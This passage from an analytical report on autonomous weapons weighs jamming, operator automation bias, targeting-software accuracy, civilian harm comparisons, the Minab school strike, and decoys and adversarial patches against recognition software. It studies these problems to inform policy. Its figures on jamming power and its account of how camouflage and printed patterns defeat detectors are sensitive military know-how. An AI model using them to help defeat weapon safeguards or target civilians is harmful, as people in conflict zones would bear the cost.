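Under light jamming the two rules give similar results, and an army could reasonably choose to have its weapons stop when the link goes silent and accept the loss of nine targets. Under heavy jamming, the army loses 72 of the 90 lawful attacks if the weapons stop. If they continue, they make eight of the ten mistakes the operator was meant to prevent.

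A weapon that stops when it loses its link also rewards the enemy for jamming, which is the objection critics of the narrow link press hardest. The best answer is processing gain. If a 10-watt jammer can block a video link, blocking a 100-bit link from the same place would take 500 kilowatts, and such a transmitter is expensive and easy to find. The enemy can instead put small jammers close to what it wants to protect. This works badly if the operator has already approved the target from farther out, because terminal guidance can then finish the attack without a link. Losing the link at that stage is also much less troubling than losing it during the search, because a person has chosen the target.

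The answer is weaker when approval relies on images, because blocking them takes only 500 times as much jamming power as blocking video. Where ten watts would block video, five kilowatts would block images, and a vehicle with a generator could supply that. But the jamming signal would have to reach the operator's receiver, and the operator can move away from the jammer or use a directional antenna.

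A rule that lets a weapon attack when it receives no message from its operator has a different weakness, which is that it can appear to provide human control in testing and training, where the link usually works, but provide almost none in a war. It also gives defenders a reason to hesitate before jamming, since cutting the link may leave a weapon searching over their own city, as one Ukrainian adviser believes happened in Kyiv.

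Designers can soften the choice by having the weapon wait a few minutes for the link to return before it aborts. An army could also have weapons over land stop when the link fails, but let a missile that hunts warships in an empty stretch of sea continue. In the missile's case, the empty sea and the target profile protect civilians. The link offers no protection while it is down, so a commander who allows attacks during that time has to be able to justify them as if the weapon had no link at all.

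Commanders who are losing drones to jamming will also be under pressure to abandon the stop rule if they can do so by changing a software setting, and the pressure will be greatest in the battles where the jamming is worst.

### How well people check a machine's suggestion

The example above assumed a perfect operator. Real operators tend to accept a machine's suggestions without enough checking (automation bias), and they sometimes reject good advice because it comes from a machine (algorithm aversion).

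In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested both with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each person had seven or ten seconds to judge whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. They did not know that the advice was right or wrong at random. People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received advice. A little knowledge of AI seems to make people trust its advice more than no knowledge does. With AI advice, the estimated chance of a change was 20 per cent among those who knew least about AI, 25 per cent among those with a middling background and 16 per cent among those with the most.

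Changing an answer can be reasonable, since the advice was often correct. The task was also hard. Participants got only about 53 per cent right in practice, when guessing would give 50, and someone who is close to guessing has good reason to listen to advice. An operator looking at a blurred picture may be in the same position, which makes the experiment more relevant to a narrow link and more worrying.

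Soldiers may be better than the public at rejecting wrong advice from an AI. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Cadets followed wrong AI advice an estimated 8 per cent of the time, and the public 18 per cent. Cadets also responded more to whether the adviser had been extensively tested, which is the kind of trust an army would want to teach.

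Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that training made the difference. The cadets volunteered, and they were already much better at the task, getting 77 per cent right in practice against 52 per cent for the public, although the statistical model allows for this difference. They also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This figure is probably too high, because the number of cadet trials analysed, 516, is almost exactly the number of easy rounds with AI advice. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which a cadet had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

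*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports a much gloomier result. Participants saw eight pictures in quick succession, each for about two-thirds of a second and with a symbol marking enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the pictures again without its symbol, said whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian, heard a robot's opinion, and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot disagreed at random in half of the trials. When it did, participants reversed their identification 58 per cent of the time in a laboratory experiment (135 people) and 67 per cent of the time in an online one (423 people). In those trials, accuracy fell from 72 to 54 per cent in the laboratory and from 65 to 41 per cent online.

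Holbrook and colleagues did not try to imitate real targeting, and their participants were not soldiers. The second picture contained nothing that could settle the question, so people had only a faint memory to weigh against the robot's answer. In the easier rounds at West Point, the deciding feature was still visible in the picture, and most cadets relied on what they saw. This difference may explain most of the large gap between the two sets of results.

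Practice with good software may make these errors more likely. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more of them when automation is always highly accurate than when its accuracy varies. An operator who has approved 200 correct suggestions in a row is poorly prepared to catch a wrong one. Rejecting a correct suggestion can also be deadly. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

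Workload adds to these problems. If one operator supervises ten drones and each sends a candidate every two minutes, a new image arrives every 12 seconds, which leaves little more time than Horowitz and Kahn allowed for an aircraft. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*, a 2025 study of drones that fly alongside fighter pilots, warns that a pilot rushing to choose from a machine's list of targets could fail to notice that a civilian aircraft had been wrongly labelled. The ICRC calls supervision with the ability to intervene an absolute minimum but "no panacea". It also identifies another difficulty, a "moral buffer", which is the distance that a machine can put between people and the results of their decisions.

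In *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, who studied air-defence accidents as well as cars and airliners, think that training and design can reduce the bias. One promising design makes the operator judge the picture before the software's label appears. Holbrook and colleagues suggest something similar, citing research in which forced deliberation reduced overreliance on AI in meal planning. It may not work as well for missile strikes, but it needs no extra bandwidth, because the label is only a few bits and can be delayed.

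### When a small image is a real check

An image can support a decision only if it shows what makes the target lawful. A greyscale picture of 320 by 240 points fits into 160,000 bits at about two bits a point. If it covers ground 100 metres wide, each point represents 31 centimetres, so a seven-metre truck is about 22 points long and a person seen from above is one or two points across. An operator could tell the truck from a house, but perhaps not a military truck from a farmer's, and could easily miss people beside it.

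Zooming in to a width of 20 metres makes the truck 112 pixels long and may reveal a gun or a red cross, but it leaves the bus 30 metres away out of the picture. The drone could send both a wide and a close picture, which would take 32 seconds instead of 16. One image may be enough for a warship or a large radar, but a still picture at any resolution is a poor basis for deciding whether to attack a man who may be surrendering, because the decision depends on what he does next.

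The operator's other information can matter more than the image. An operator who knows that evacuees are using a road, or that friendly troops have just entered a village, can refuse a strike on a truck even when the image is clear. The software does not have that information, and a person with an independent reason to refuse is less prone to automation bias. The 100-bit abort code is therefore valuable even on a link too slow for images.

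DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, argues that the Pentagon should stop judging AI by whether a human is in or on the loop and ask how much control people keep over the process. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* identifies the main danger as how people rely on machines. An army could test this by mixing known mistakes into the images operators see in training and exercises. Operators who approve 95 per cent of real tanks but only 10 per cent of planted tractors are catching most of the software's errors. If they approve 90 per cent of the tractors, their approval adds almost nothing to the software's choice, however well the link resists jamming.

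## Would onboard targeting harm fewer civilians than the alternatives?

If an operator's approval can add almost nothing to the software's choice, an army might do no worse by letting the software choose alone. Some supporters of autonomous weapons say that machines could even kill fewer civilians than people do. If they are right, losing contact with a weapon would do much less harm than the ICRC fears.

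### Why machines might do better than soldiers

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, makes the best-known version of this argument in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*. He argues that a robot can be careful because it does not need to protect itself. A soldier who can't tell whether an approaching man is armed may shoot first, since waiting could be fatal. A robot can hold its fire until it has better evidence, and its commander can accept losing it. Arkin adds that machines need not feel fear or anger, may come to have better sensors than people, and could combine reports from many sources faster than people can.

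He backs the comparison with a 2006 report from the US Surgeon General's Office on troops in Iraq. About a tenth of soldiers and marines reported mistreating civilians, and 17 per cent agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. But the mistreatment consisted of hitting or kicking people and damaging property unnecessarily. A drone that searches for vehicles would not replace soldiers in those encounters.

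Arkin also thinks that "scenario fulfilment", the habit of fitting new information to what one expects, contributed to the USS Vincennes crew's attack on the Iranian airliner. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026), the law professor Rebecca Crootof blames the crew's deference to a combat system that had given the airliner a fighter's symbol. Her account conflicts with the one in which the crew rejected a correct identification, so the case is weak evidence in favour of either people or machines.

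Arkin's strongest point is about self-protection, but a weapon doesn't have to select its own targets to have this advantage. The pilot of an FPV drone is in no danger from the person being watched and can risk losing the aircraft instead of shooting when in doubt. Fear is still a problem when the crew is protecting somebody else. CNA (2018), an American research organisation that analyses military operations, describes an attack in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, in February 2010. The crew of a Predator drone watched vehicles for about three and a half hours, believing they threatened a US team on the ground. Analysts studying the video told the crew that children were present, but the ground team never received this information. Helicopters then fired on the vehicles and caused 23 civilian casualties.

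Arkin called his designs very preliminary and did not claim that a machine could already do better. He listed telling combatants from civilians among the "daunting problems" that remained. In a later exchange, he limited his case to specialised missions, such as countering snipers, and to high-intensity wars between states. Conroy (2024), in *Spotlight Panel on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, agrees that such weapons could comply with the law better than people do, but she worries that armies have shown too little interest in paying for the controls that would make this happen.

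In *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a paper for the UN expert group, the US government makes the more practical argument that accurate weapons need fewer shots and smaller warheads. In the Vietnam War, hundreds of sorties over seven years failed to destroy the Thanh Hoa bridge before a few laser-guided bombs did. The government also argues that sending robots ahead of a patrol gives soldiers more time to work out who is shooting at them before they fire back.

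The bridge example shows the value of guidance, but people had chosen the target. A closer precedent in the same paper is the CBU-105, a bomb that releases smaller munitions with sensors to find and attack armoured vehicles. Older bombs scattered unguided munitions. The paper doesn't compare the number of civilian deaths from weapons that select targets with the number from weapons that don't.

### How often the software would be right

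Targeting software can be very accurate overall and still be wrong about most of the objects it marks as targets. Suppose a weapon flies over a rural district and its sensors detect 1,000 objects, of which five are targets. Its software correctly marks 95 per cent of targets and wrongly marks 1 per cent of other objects. On average, it marks 4.75 of the five targets and 9.95 of the 995 other objects. It therefore classifies about 99 per cent of all the objects correctly, but only about one in three of the objects it marks is a target.

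Suppose a person checks each mark, removing 90 per cent of the false ones and keeping 95 per cent of the true ones. About 4.5 true marks and one false mark remain, so 82 per cent are right. If the person trusted the machine too readily and removed only 40 per cent of the false marks, 43 per cent of the remaining marks would be right.

The general formula is:

Share of marks that are right = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

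Here p is the share of objects that are targets, r is the share of targets the software recognises, and f is the false-positive rate. Only p changes in the table; the software and the human check stay the same.

| Illustrative setting | Targets per 1,000 objects | Marks that are right | Right after a human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town | 1 | 9 per cent | 47 per cent |
| Rural district | 5 | 32 per cent | 82 per cent |
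| Supply road near the front | 100 | 91 per cent | 99 per cent |
| Sea area that civilian ships avoid | 500 | 99 per cent | 99.9 per cent |

A claim that a weapon is "95 per cent accurate" therefore means little unless we know where it will search. At sea, the human check improves the result by less than one percentage point. In the town, most marks are wrong even after the check. To get nine marks in ten right in the rural district without a human check, the software could wrongly mark only about one non-target in 1,900.

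The calculation may exaggerate the danger, since an object wrongly marked as a target can be a wreck or a haystack with nobody near it. It also treats errors as independent, which they may not be. Software that mistakes one model of bus for a troop carrier may do so every time, so a weapon could do well in trials and then fail repeatedly in a city that uses that bus. The calculation leaves out enemy attempts to deceive the weapon.

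Published figures for recognition accuracy in field conditions are well below 95 per cent. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites 2024 Pentagon data showing that Maven, the US military's main AI targeting system, identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. In 2021 an experimental US Air Force system was right about 25 per cent of the time, although its own confidence estimate was 90 per cent.

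These figures are old for such a fast-moving field, and Maven helps people plan strikes rather than steering a weapon. The figures also combine missed targets with false alarms, so none can replace the 1 per cent in the calculation. They are more useful as evidence that performance can fall sharply when conditions change, and that software may not detect this.

Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Livingstone that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of the targets at the front because the rest are camouflaged. He thinks it works well against large offensives, where vehicles are in the open. A missed target doesn't kill a civilian, but the more targets the software misses, the larger the share of its marks that are false. If the software in the rural district found only 45 per cent of the targets, the share of its marks that are correct would fall from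 32 to 18 per cent. Matviyuk says his company leaves the final strike to an operator in order to protect civilians.

### What the weapon would replace

Whether it is acceptable for only one mark in three to be correct depends partly on what the army would do otherwise. The next table compares three ways of destroying a target, again with illustrative numbers. In this example, each drone hits whatever it attacks, and each attack on a wrong object kills two civilians. The alternative is to fire 40 unguided shells per target, and each shell kills anyone in the open within an area of a tenth of a hectare. The rural district has 0.5 civilians in the open per hectare, and the town has 10.

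| Method | Civilian deaths per target destroyed, rural district | Civilian deaths per target destroyed, town |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided shells | 2 | 40 |
| Drone that selects its own targets | 4.2 | 21 |
| Drone whose operator checks each mark | 0.4 | 2.2 |

Onboard targeting compares best with **unguided fire**, but the drone does not always kill fewer civilians. In the town, shells land among so many people that even a drone that is usually wrong kills about half as many civilians as shelling does. In the rural district, the drone kills about twice as many as shelling, because shells mostly land in empty fields while the drone seeks out objects that people may be using. On the supply road, where one object in ten is a target, the drone would kill only about 0.2 civilians per target.

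Shells have another advantage not shown in the table. They scatter around a point that someone has chosen, so a commander can check that area for civilians, and people there can take cover after the first explosion. A searching drone may strike anywhere in a much larger area. A weapon can also harm fewer civilians than shelling and still be unlawful, since it is hard to imagine a single truck that would justify killing 21 civilians.

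**A piloted drone with a good link** is a much stronger alternative. On these numbers, removing the operator from the decision raises civilian deaths about tenfold in both settings. Supporters of autonomy can reply that real operators are far worse than the one in the example. They can cite CNA's finding that misidentification, in which forces mistake civilians for the enemy and attack them, accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan.

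In Kunar province in May 2011, soldiers whose post had been attacked every day for a week saw four people digging and moving rocks on a ridge. One seemed to have a weapon slung over their back. The soldiers attacked, killing one girl and wounding four. The girls, aged six to 17, had been cutting grass with sickles. A Pentagon archive that The New York Times examined contains similar cases from the war against Islamic State. In Ramadi in 2015, American forces struck a building after watching a man drag in an "unknown heavy object" that was actually a child.

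The weapons hit what their users aimed at, so better guidance would not have prevented these deaths. Better target recognition might have prevented them, but software that looks for weapons could also mistake a sickle for a rifle. At Kunar, Arkin's advice to wait would have helped more than a sharper sensor, and a commander could also order the operator of a remotely controlled drone to wait.

A pilot's good view of the target does not guarantee that civilians will be spared either. CNA cites a study which found that drones in Afghanistan caused civilian casualty incidents at ten times the rate of manned aircraft, despite their high-resolution cameras and precise weapons. The finding applies to one period of one war. CNA attributes the higher rate to complicated chains of command, poor sharing of information, and a mistaken belief that drones were precise enough to make careful procedures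 unnecessary, which an army could easily come to believe about AI too.

Human targeting can also improve. From 2009, NATO-led forces in Afghanistan moved more decisions to the planning stage and spent more time learning what normal civilian activity looked like. They then caused fewer civilian casualties, with no apparent loss of military effectiveness. An autonomous weapon should therefore have to outperform a well-run human system, not just improve on the worst human errors.

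CNA proposes comparing how often autonomous and other weapons attack the wrong people or objects. It suggests that if autonomous weapons did so less often, using them might count as one of the precautions the law requires. The United Kingdom has complained, in a statement Jensen quotes, that critics offer no clear empirical evidence that existing law is inadequate. Supporters of the humanitarian case for autonomous weapons have a similar problem with evidence, because they would need counts of attacks on the wrong people or objects by both kinds of weapon in similar places. Testing whether the software follows its rules would not be enough, because a weapon could attack only objects that match its target profile and still kill a farmer who had bought an old army truck.

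Some pilots may also attack civilians deliberately. UN News' *‘Hunted’ by drones* (2026) reports that many people near the front in Ukraine feel hunted by short-range drones when they shop, cycle or walk their dogs. Software that accepted only tanks as targets would stop a pilot from targeting them. But whoever commands the pilot also decides the target profile, so software protects civilians much better from a rogue pilot than from an army that wants to terrorise a town.

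Under jamming, the most important comparison is with the same drone crashing blind after its link fails. Terminal guidance is safer than a blind crash because the drone continues towards a target a pilot has chosen. Supporters say the same of drones that home on targets in general, but this is usually false of a drone that starts searching for a new target.

Suppose a small drone falls at random and its warhead kills anyone within five metres. On average, it would kill 0.004 civilians in the rural district and 0.08 in the town. If it searched and attacked the first thing its recognition software marked as a target, the averages would be about 1.4 and 1.8. They are higher because the software directs the drone towards vehicles and buildings, where people are, while most places it could fall at random have nobody in them.

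Heavy long-range drones carry more explosive. If the warhead kills within 25 metres, a random fall in the town would kill about two people. Steering such a drone to the depot its planners had chosen, or to an empty field, would be much safer than letting it drop. Either option needs onboard navigation but doesn't require the drone to select a target. The designer can also make the warhead disarm itself. Self-disarming is one of the older forms of automation that the United States recommends for protecting civilians.

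**No attack at all** is often the alternative when an enemy column is far behind the front and jamming has cut the link. The comparison then has to include what the enemy would do if left alone. In the rural district, the searching drone kills 4.2 civilians for each target it destroys. Attacking a rocket launcher that would otherwise kill ten people in a nearby town therefore saves lives on balance, but attacking an empty supply truck probably doesn't.

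The legal test differs somewhat from this calculation, because a commander can't excuse a strike on a bus by pointing to lives saved elsewhere. A commander who launches an autonomous weapon also can't know whether it will find the launcher or the truck.

### The school in Minab

A strike on an Iranian girls' school is recent evidence that people can approve a terrible target. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media, cited by KEYT, said that 168 children and 14 adults died. Other counts are lower, but in all of them most of the victims were children.

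The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside its perimeter. CNN's sources said that US Central Command had drawn up the coordinates from old intelligence that did not show the school. Yet a Washington Post analysis of satellite images, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that a wall had separated the school from the base since 2015 and that the school had separate entrances by early 2016. An outdoor play area was also visible on Google Earth.

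As of July, the Pentagon had not released its findings on the strike, according to an Associated Press report carried by 95.5 WSB, *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026). The same report quotes President Trump as saying "I don't think it was us." In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon would withhold the findings until after 3 November at the earliest. Explanations of the strike therefore rest largely on unnamed officials.

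Those officials disagree about the role of AI. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officers and others familiar with the campaign, who said analysts had missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school. Lawyers check the target list, and reviewers normally recheck targets in the last day or two before a strike, so there were several chances to catch the mistake. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a later Bloomberg investigation in which officials listed overreliance on AI as one cause, along with flawed intelligence, outdated images and staffing cuts, which is a much weaker claim than the headline's. The two accounts are compatible, since software can pass on old human errors faster than people can check them.

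Software on board the missile probably would not have saved the school. A missile like Storm Shadow compares its camera view with a stored picture to confirm that it has reached the building its planners chose. The new wall might have caused a mismatch if the picture predated it, but with a recent picture the view would have matched and the missile would have hit the school accurately.

Software that could recognise schools would have had a better chance, but little time. A missile travelling at 880 kilometres an hour covers its last two kilometres in about eight seconds, and at a low angle a roof or a wall can hide a playground. If the children were indoors, the camera would have shown only a building. The software would also have needed authority to overrule the coordinates, which armies may hesitate to grant if the software often mistakes barracks for schools.

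The ICRC has proposed limiting these weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as warships and radars. A target profile that narrow would have excluded the school, but it would also have excluded the offices on the naval base, which the United States wanted to hit.

AI might have helped most before launch. Albergotti thinks closer study of the satellite images or a simple internet search could have prevented the strike. The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times report, describes an automated check that could compare target lists with public services such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to review. According to the same report, the military had missed a note saying the site was a school. CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* similarly uses more than 2,000 real incidents to look for problems that AI could help solve.

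These checks don't require the weapon to select targets, and jamming the weapon in flight can't undo them. Minab therefore supports using AI to check human decisions, but it offers little support for onboard target selection. It is also evidence against treating human approval as sufficient. In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's centre for civilian protection by about 90 per cent and reduced Central Command's civilian casualty team from ten people to one, according to a Politico report that Livingstone cites.

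### When safer attacks become more common

A weapon can harm fewer civilians in each attack but more in total, because armies tend to attack more often when attacks are cheap and put none of their own soldiers at risk. Albergotti warns that automation could "make deadly errors at scale". Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, argues in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that taking people out of the decision makes it easier to kill, and so easier to go to war.

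Suppose an army carries out 100 artillery attacks a month, which kill an average of 0.4 civilians each, or 40 in total. It then buys drones that kill an average of 0.2 civilians per attack, and because they are cheap it carries out 300 drone attacks a month. Even if the drones replace all the artillery, the total rises to 60. At these rates, drones lower the total only if more than half of their attacks replace artillery attacks.

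Supporters can reply that the extra attacks also destroy more of the enemy's forces, which might shorten the war or protect people on the side using the drones. The argument has force for a country defending itself against invasion, as Ukraine is. But a lower casualty rate per attack doesn't prove that the war will go that way. The enemy may also buy the same drones, and then both sides would attack more and neither would gain much.

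Speed has a similar effect on mistakes in planning. In Iran, the US military hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Maven generated hundreds of the coordinates. If one entry in 1,000 on a target list is badly wrong, an army working at that pace will hit about one wrong building a day. An army that strikes 20 targets a day will hit one about every seven weeks, and has more time to find the error first.

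The figures from Ukraine are consistent with the objection but can't prove it. UN monitors verified 1,396 civilians killed and 7,978 injured in the first half of 2026, 37 per cent more casualties than a year earlier, and they attribute the increase largely to long-range missiles and drones. Near the front, casualties reached a monthly record of 89 killed and 588 injured in June, and short-range drones caused most of them. In September 2025, such drones caused nearly 30 per cent of all civilian casualties in the country, according to UN News' *Civilians in Ukraine face death and injury amid new attacks* (2025).

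A small drone that a pilot steers on to one vehicle is about as precise as a cheap weapon gets, so precision has clearly not been enough to keep civilians safe. But the UN figures don't show how many attacks each side made, so they can't separate the effect of more drones from that of worse conduct. They also don't show how the drones were controlled, so we can't tell whether any chose their own targets. This evidence fits the general view in the ICRC's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* that precise weapons may help to reduce harm but are "not beneficial in themselves", because the results depend on how armies use them.

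The law does little to limit total civilian deaths, because proportionality applies to each attack separately. An army could carry out all 300 attacks lawfully without ever having to justify the 60 deaths together.

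## Can decoys and false signals fool a weapon nobody is watching?

The wrongful attacks counted so far were accidents, such as software mistaking a haystack for a tank, but an enemy can also cause mistakes on purpose. Ukrainska Pravda's *Destroy me quickly* (2024) reports that British forces set out 500 dummy tanks and 150 dummy guns to mislead the German command before the battle of El Alamein in 1942. German officers could at least compare reports and order a second look, whereas a drone that has lost contact has only its own sensors and the software it carried at launch.

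### How software finds a match

A camera turns a scene into a grid of numbers. Recognition software, usually a neural network, runs the grid through many layers of calculation. The early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges, and later ones to larger patterns such as wheels or a gun barrel. For each object it finds, the software outputs a position, a class such as "tank", and a confidence between 0 and 1. If the class belongs to the target profile and the confidence is above a set threshold, often 0.5, the weapon can attack. Software for radar and infrared sensors processes those sensors' measurements in much the same way.

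Whether a decoy fools the software depends on how closely the sensor readings resemble its training examples. The ICRC warned in 2019 that "machines do not see like humans", because they do not understand meaning or context and so make mistakes a person never would. A scout might wonder why a tank in a muddy field has left no tracks, but the software will report a tank anyway unless its designers thought to include that clue.

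An enemy who knows the profile can therefore fake readings that match it where there is no target, or change a real target's readings so that they no longer match. The profile may be easy to learn. Ukrainian officials read it in the code of the Zaporizhzhia drone, and an enemy without a captured drone can still watch what such drones attack and what they fly past.

### Three outcomes and what they cost

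A deceived weapon may waste itself on a decoy, miss a disguised target, or attack civilians or its own side.

Designers can reduce either of the first two errors by moving the threshold, but the other then increases. Suppose ten missile launchers and 30 decoys stand in the search area, and the software marks 90 per cent of the launchers and half of the decoys as targets. A weapon that picks at random from the nine launchers and 15 decoys marked has a 38 per cent chance of picking a launcher. With a higher threshold, the software might mark five launchers and three decoys. That would raise the chance to 63 per cent but leave half the launchers unmarked.

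A strike on a decoy wastes a weapon that could have hit a real target. The attacker may also wrongly record a working launcher as destroyed. When the software fails to recognize a disguised target, that target remains in action, and a weapon that keeps searching has more time to find and attack something it should not.

An enemy could cause the third outcome by making civilian objects fit the profile, or by spoofing the weapon's satellite receiver so that it searches the wrong place. A decoy meant only to waste weapons can have the same effect if it stands on an inhabited street, because an accurate hit may kill the people next door. Additional Protocol I lists camouflage and decoys as lawful ruses of war. It forbids using civilians as shields, but the attacker still has a duty to spare them if a defender breaks that rule.

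Deception also undermines limits set before launch. In the earlier example of a small search area with eight civilian trucks, an enemy who raised the weapon's error rate from 1 to 30 per cent would raise the expected number of wrongful attacks from 0.08 to 2.4, even if the weapon stayed within its boundary and time limit. Some enemies may want such an attack for its political effect, as Senator Gallego (2026) has warned the Pentagon.

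### Decoys in Kosovo and Ukraine

The best-documented count of strikes on decoys comes from NATO's bombing of Yugoslav forces in Kosovo in 1999. Castle (1999), in *Doubts still linger over Nato's war evidence*, reported that 35 experts visited 429 locations after the war and that NATO reviewed 181 claimed strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns. Investigators found 26 wrecks and accepted another 67 hits on other evidence. They found that 19 claims were duplicates and nine strikes had hit decoys, and they could not confirm the other 60.

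Excluding duplicates, at least 9 of 162 strikes, or 6 per cent, hit decoys. If every unconfirmed strike also hit a decoy, the share would be 43 per cent, though some of those strikes probably missed altogether. Even the 43 per cent figure depends on the 67 accepted hits being real, and *Disjointed War*, a study by the American research organisation RAND, gives reasons to doubt that they were. A separate assessment team found no drag marks to suggest that Yugoslav forces had towed damaged vehicles away, and Yugoslavia's declared stock of tanks fell by only nine over the year.

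Business Insider reports that NATO's commander, Wesley Clark, said his pilots had mostly recognised the decoys, while Yugoslav commanders boasted that NATO had struck hundreds of them. Both sides had reputations to protect, and NATO could not establish which account was right even with pilots' reports, cockpit video and access to the ground.

In Ukraine, wooden copies of HIMARS, an American rocket launcher, drew at least ten Russian Kalibr cruise missiles soon after they appeared in 2022. Published estimates put the price of each missile at $1 million to $6.5 million, so ten would have cost Russia $10 million to $65 million. Ukrainska Pravda says this took a week, and Ukrinform's *Ukrainian forces using dummy HIMARS to lure Russian missiles* says a few weeks. Both rely on the same Washington Post article, whose source was an unnamed Ukrainian official. The steel company Metinvest has since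 given Ukraine's forces more than 250 dummy guns and radars. CNN reported that Russia had destroyed hundreds of Ukrainian decoys, according to Ukrinform's *Russia destroyed hundreds of Ukrainian decoy weapons*.

Russian officials claimed to have destroyed at least five of Ukraine's Patriot air-defence systems by May 2025 and as many as five more later that year, although Ukraine had received only seven batteries and was still using them. Modern War Institute's *False Targets, Real Survivability*, by two American air-defence officers, also attributes this discrepancy to decoys. Some of it may be ordinary wartime exaggeration, but footage of a burning decoy still helps a government make exaggerated claims.

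People chose the targets in nearly all these cases, but in 2026 Russian forces began trying to deceive software too. *Russia 'uses dummy soldiers' to fool Ukrainian drones* (Miller, 2026) describes mannequins in trenches, and *Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg* (Brüggmann, 2026) reports that China is supplying Russia with more and more inflatable models of military equipment to attract Ukrainian drones. *Камуфляж «зебри»*, a Ukrainian-language report by Chapple, covers striped "zebra" camouflage and quotes the view that a drone will perform worse against a pattern missing from its database. The spread of these methods suggests that Russian commanders expect them to work, but a count of fooled drones would be stronger evidence that they do.

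Decoys can also fly. Russia launched 5,131 Shahed-type drones in December 2025, of which 3,065 were strike drones and the other 40 per cent were decoys, according to *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026). An interceptor that picks its own targets would have to tell the two apart or waste two shots in five on decoys.

Good numbers on satellite spoofing are much harder to find. ABC News' *Operation False Target* carries an Associated Press analysis of Ukrainian military briefings from late July 2024 onwards, in which fewer than 6 per cent of Russian drones hit a discernible target. Most of the rest crashed, were shot down or went astray because of electronic interference. Spoofing caused an unknown share of these losses. Defenders may also have little control over where a diverted drone comes down.

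### What recent tests have measured

Researchers showed more than a decade ago that tiny changes to an image could make a neural network misclassify it. They later found that printed patterns placed in front of a real camera could do the same. The 2026 experiments are closer to the conditions a drone would meet, though none used a weapon.

Stein, Eker and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage, then tested it on seven of those types (*Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, 2026). They measured mean average precision, a score out of 100 that rises when software finds more of the objects, locates them more exactly and raises fewer false alarms. The detector scored 86.6 on ordinary photographs and 56.8 on 303 photographs of vehicles under real camouflage.

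Most of these pictures were close-ups taken from the ground, in which the vehicle was still plainly visible. The main difficulty was telling similar types apart. The seven types include the Russian T-90 tank and the German Leopard 2, which fight on opposite sides in Ukraine, so a drone that confuses them could attack its own army. From the air, at a distance, the software would also have to find the vehicle.

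Stein and colleagues recovered part of the loss by using image-editing AI to add artificial camouflage to the training photographs. The table gives scores for two of the retrained versions. Multispectral camouflage is a covering designed to work against several kinds of sensor.

| Training | No camouflage | Foliage | Netting | Multispectral | All camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs only | 86.6 | 54.1 | 60.4 | 75.4 | 56.8 |
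| With artificial camouflage added | 87.7 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 70.9 | 69.9 |
| Version that did best on multispectral | 85.6 | 62.9 | 72.3 | 79.8 | 64.9 |

Retraining helped a great deal, but no version was best against everything. All versions still scored well below their results on uncamouflaged vehicles. The fall from 75.4 to 70.9 in the multispectral column may be due to chance, since results varied by several points between training runs.

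Printed patterns can hide a vehicle from a detector more effectively than camouflage. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, put a pattern designed to defeat a detector on the roof of a civilian car under a fixed overhead camera. The detector's average confidence that it saw a car fell from 0.83 to 0.01. Further training on 780 images of the same street raised confidence without the pattern to 0.96, but the pattern still cut it to 0.38, below the usual threshold. With a purpose-built defence, confidence stayed at 0.75 despite the pattern. In simulations, a random pattern in the same place left most versions of the software at around 0.8 to 0.9, so the design mattered far more than the area it covered.

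An attacker who studies the defence does better. In the same simulations, patterns designed with knowledge of the purpose-built defence lowered its confidence to between 0.48 and 0.66. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, also assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the detector. Outdoors, their most effective pattern reduced the detector's score to between 20 and 34 per cent of normal. The arrangement that worked best on the computer was not the best outdoors, which suggests that an enemy without a copy of the software or a place to test would often fail.

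*SRAW-Attack* (2026) reports successful attacks on software that recognises military targets in radar images. It also finds that some of these models rely too heavily on the ground around a vehicle. Such a model may look robust in tests and then fail when the same vehicle is parked somewhere else.

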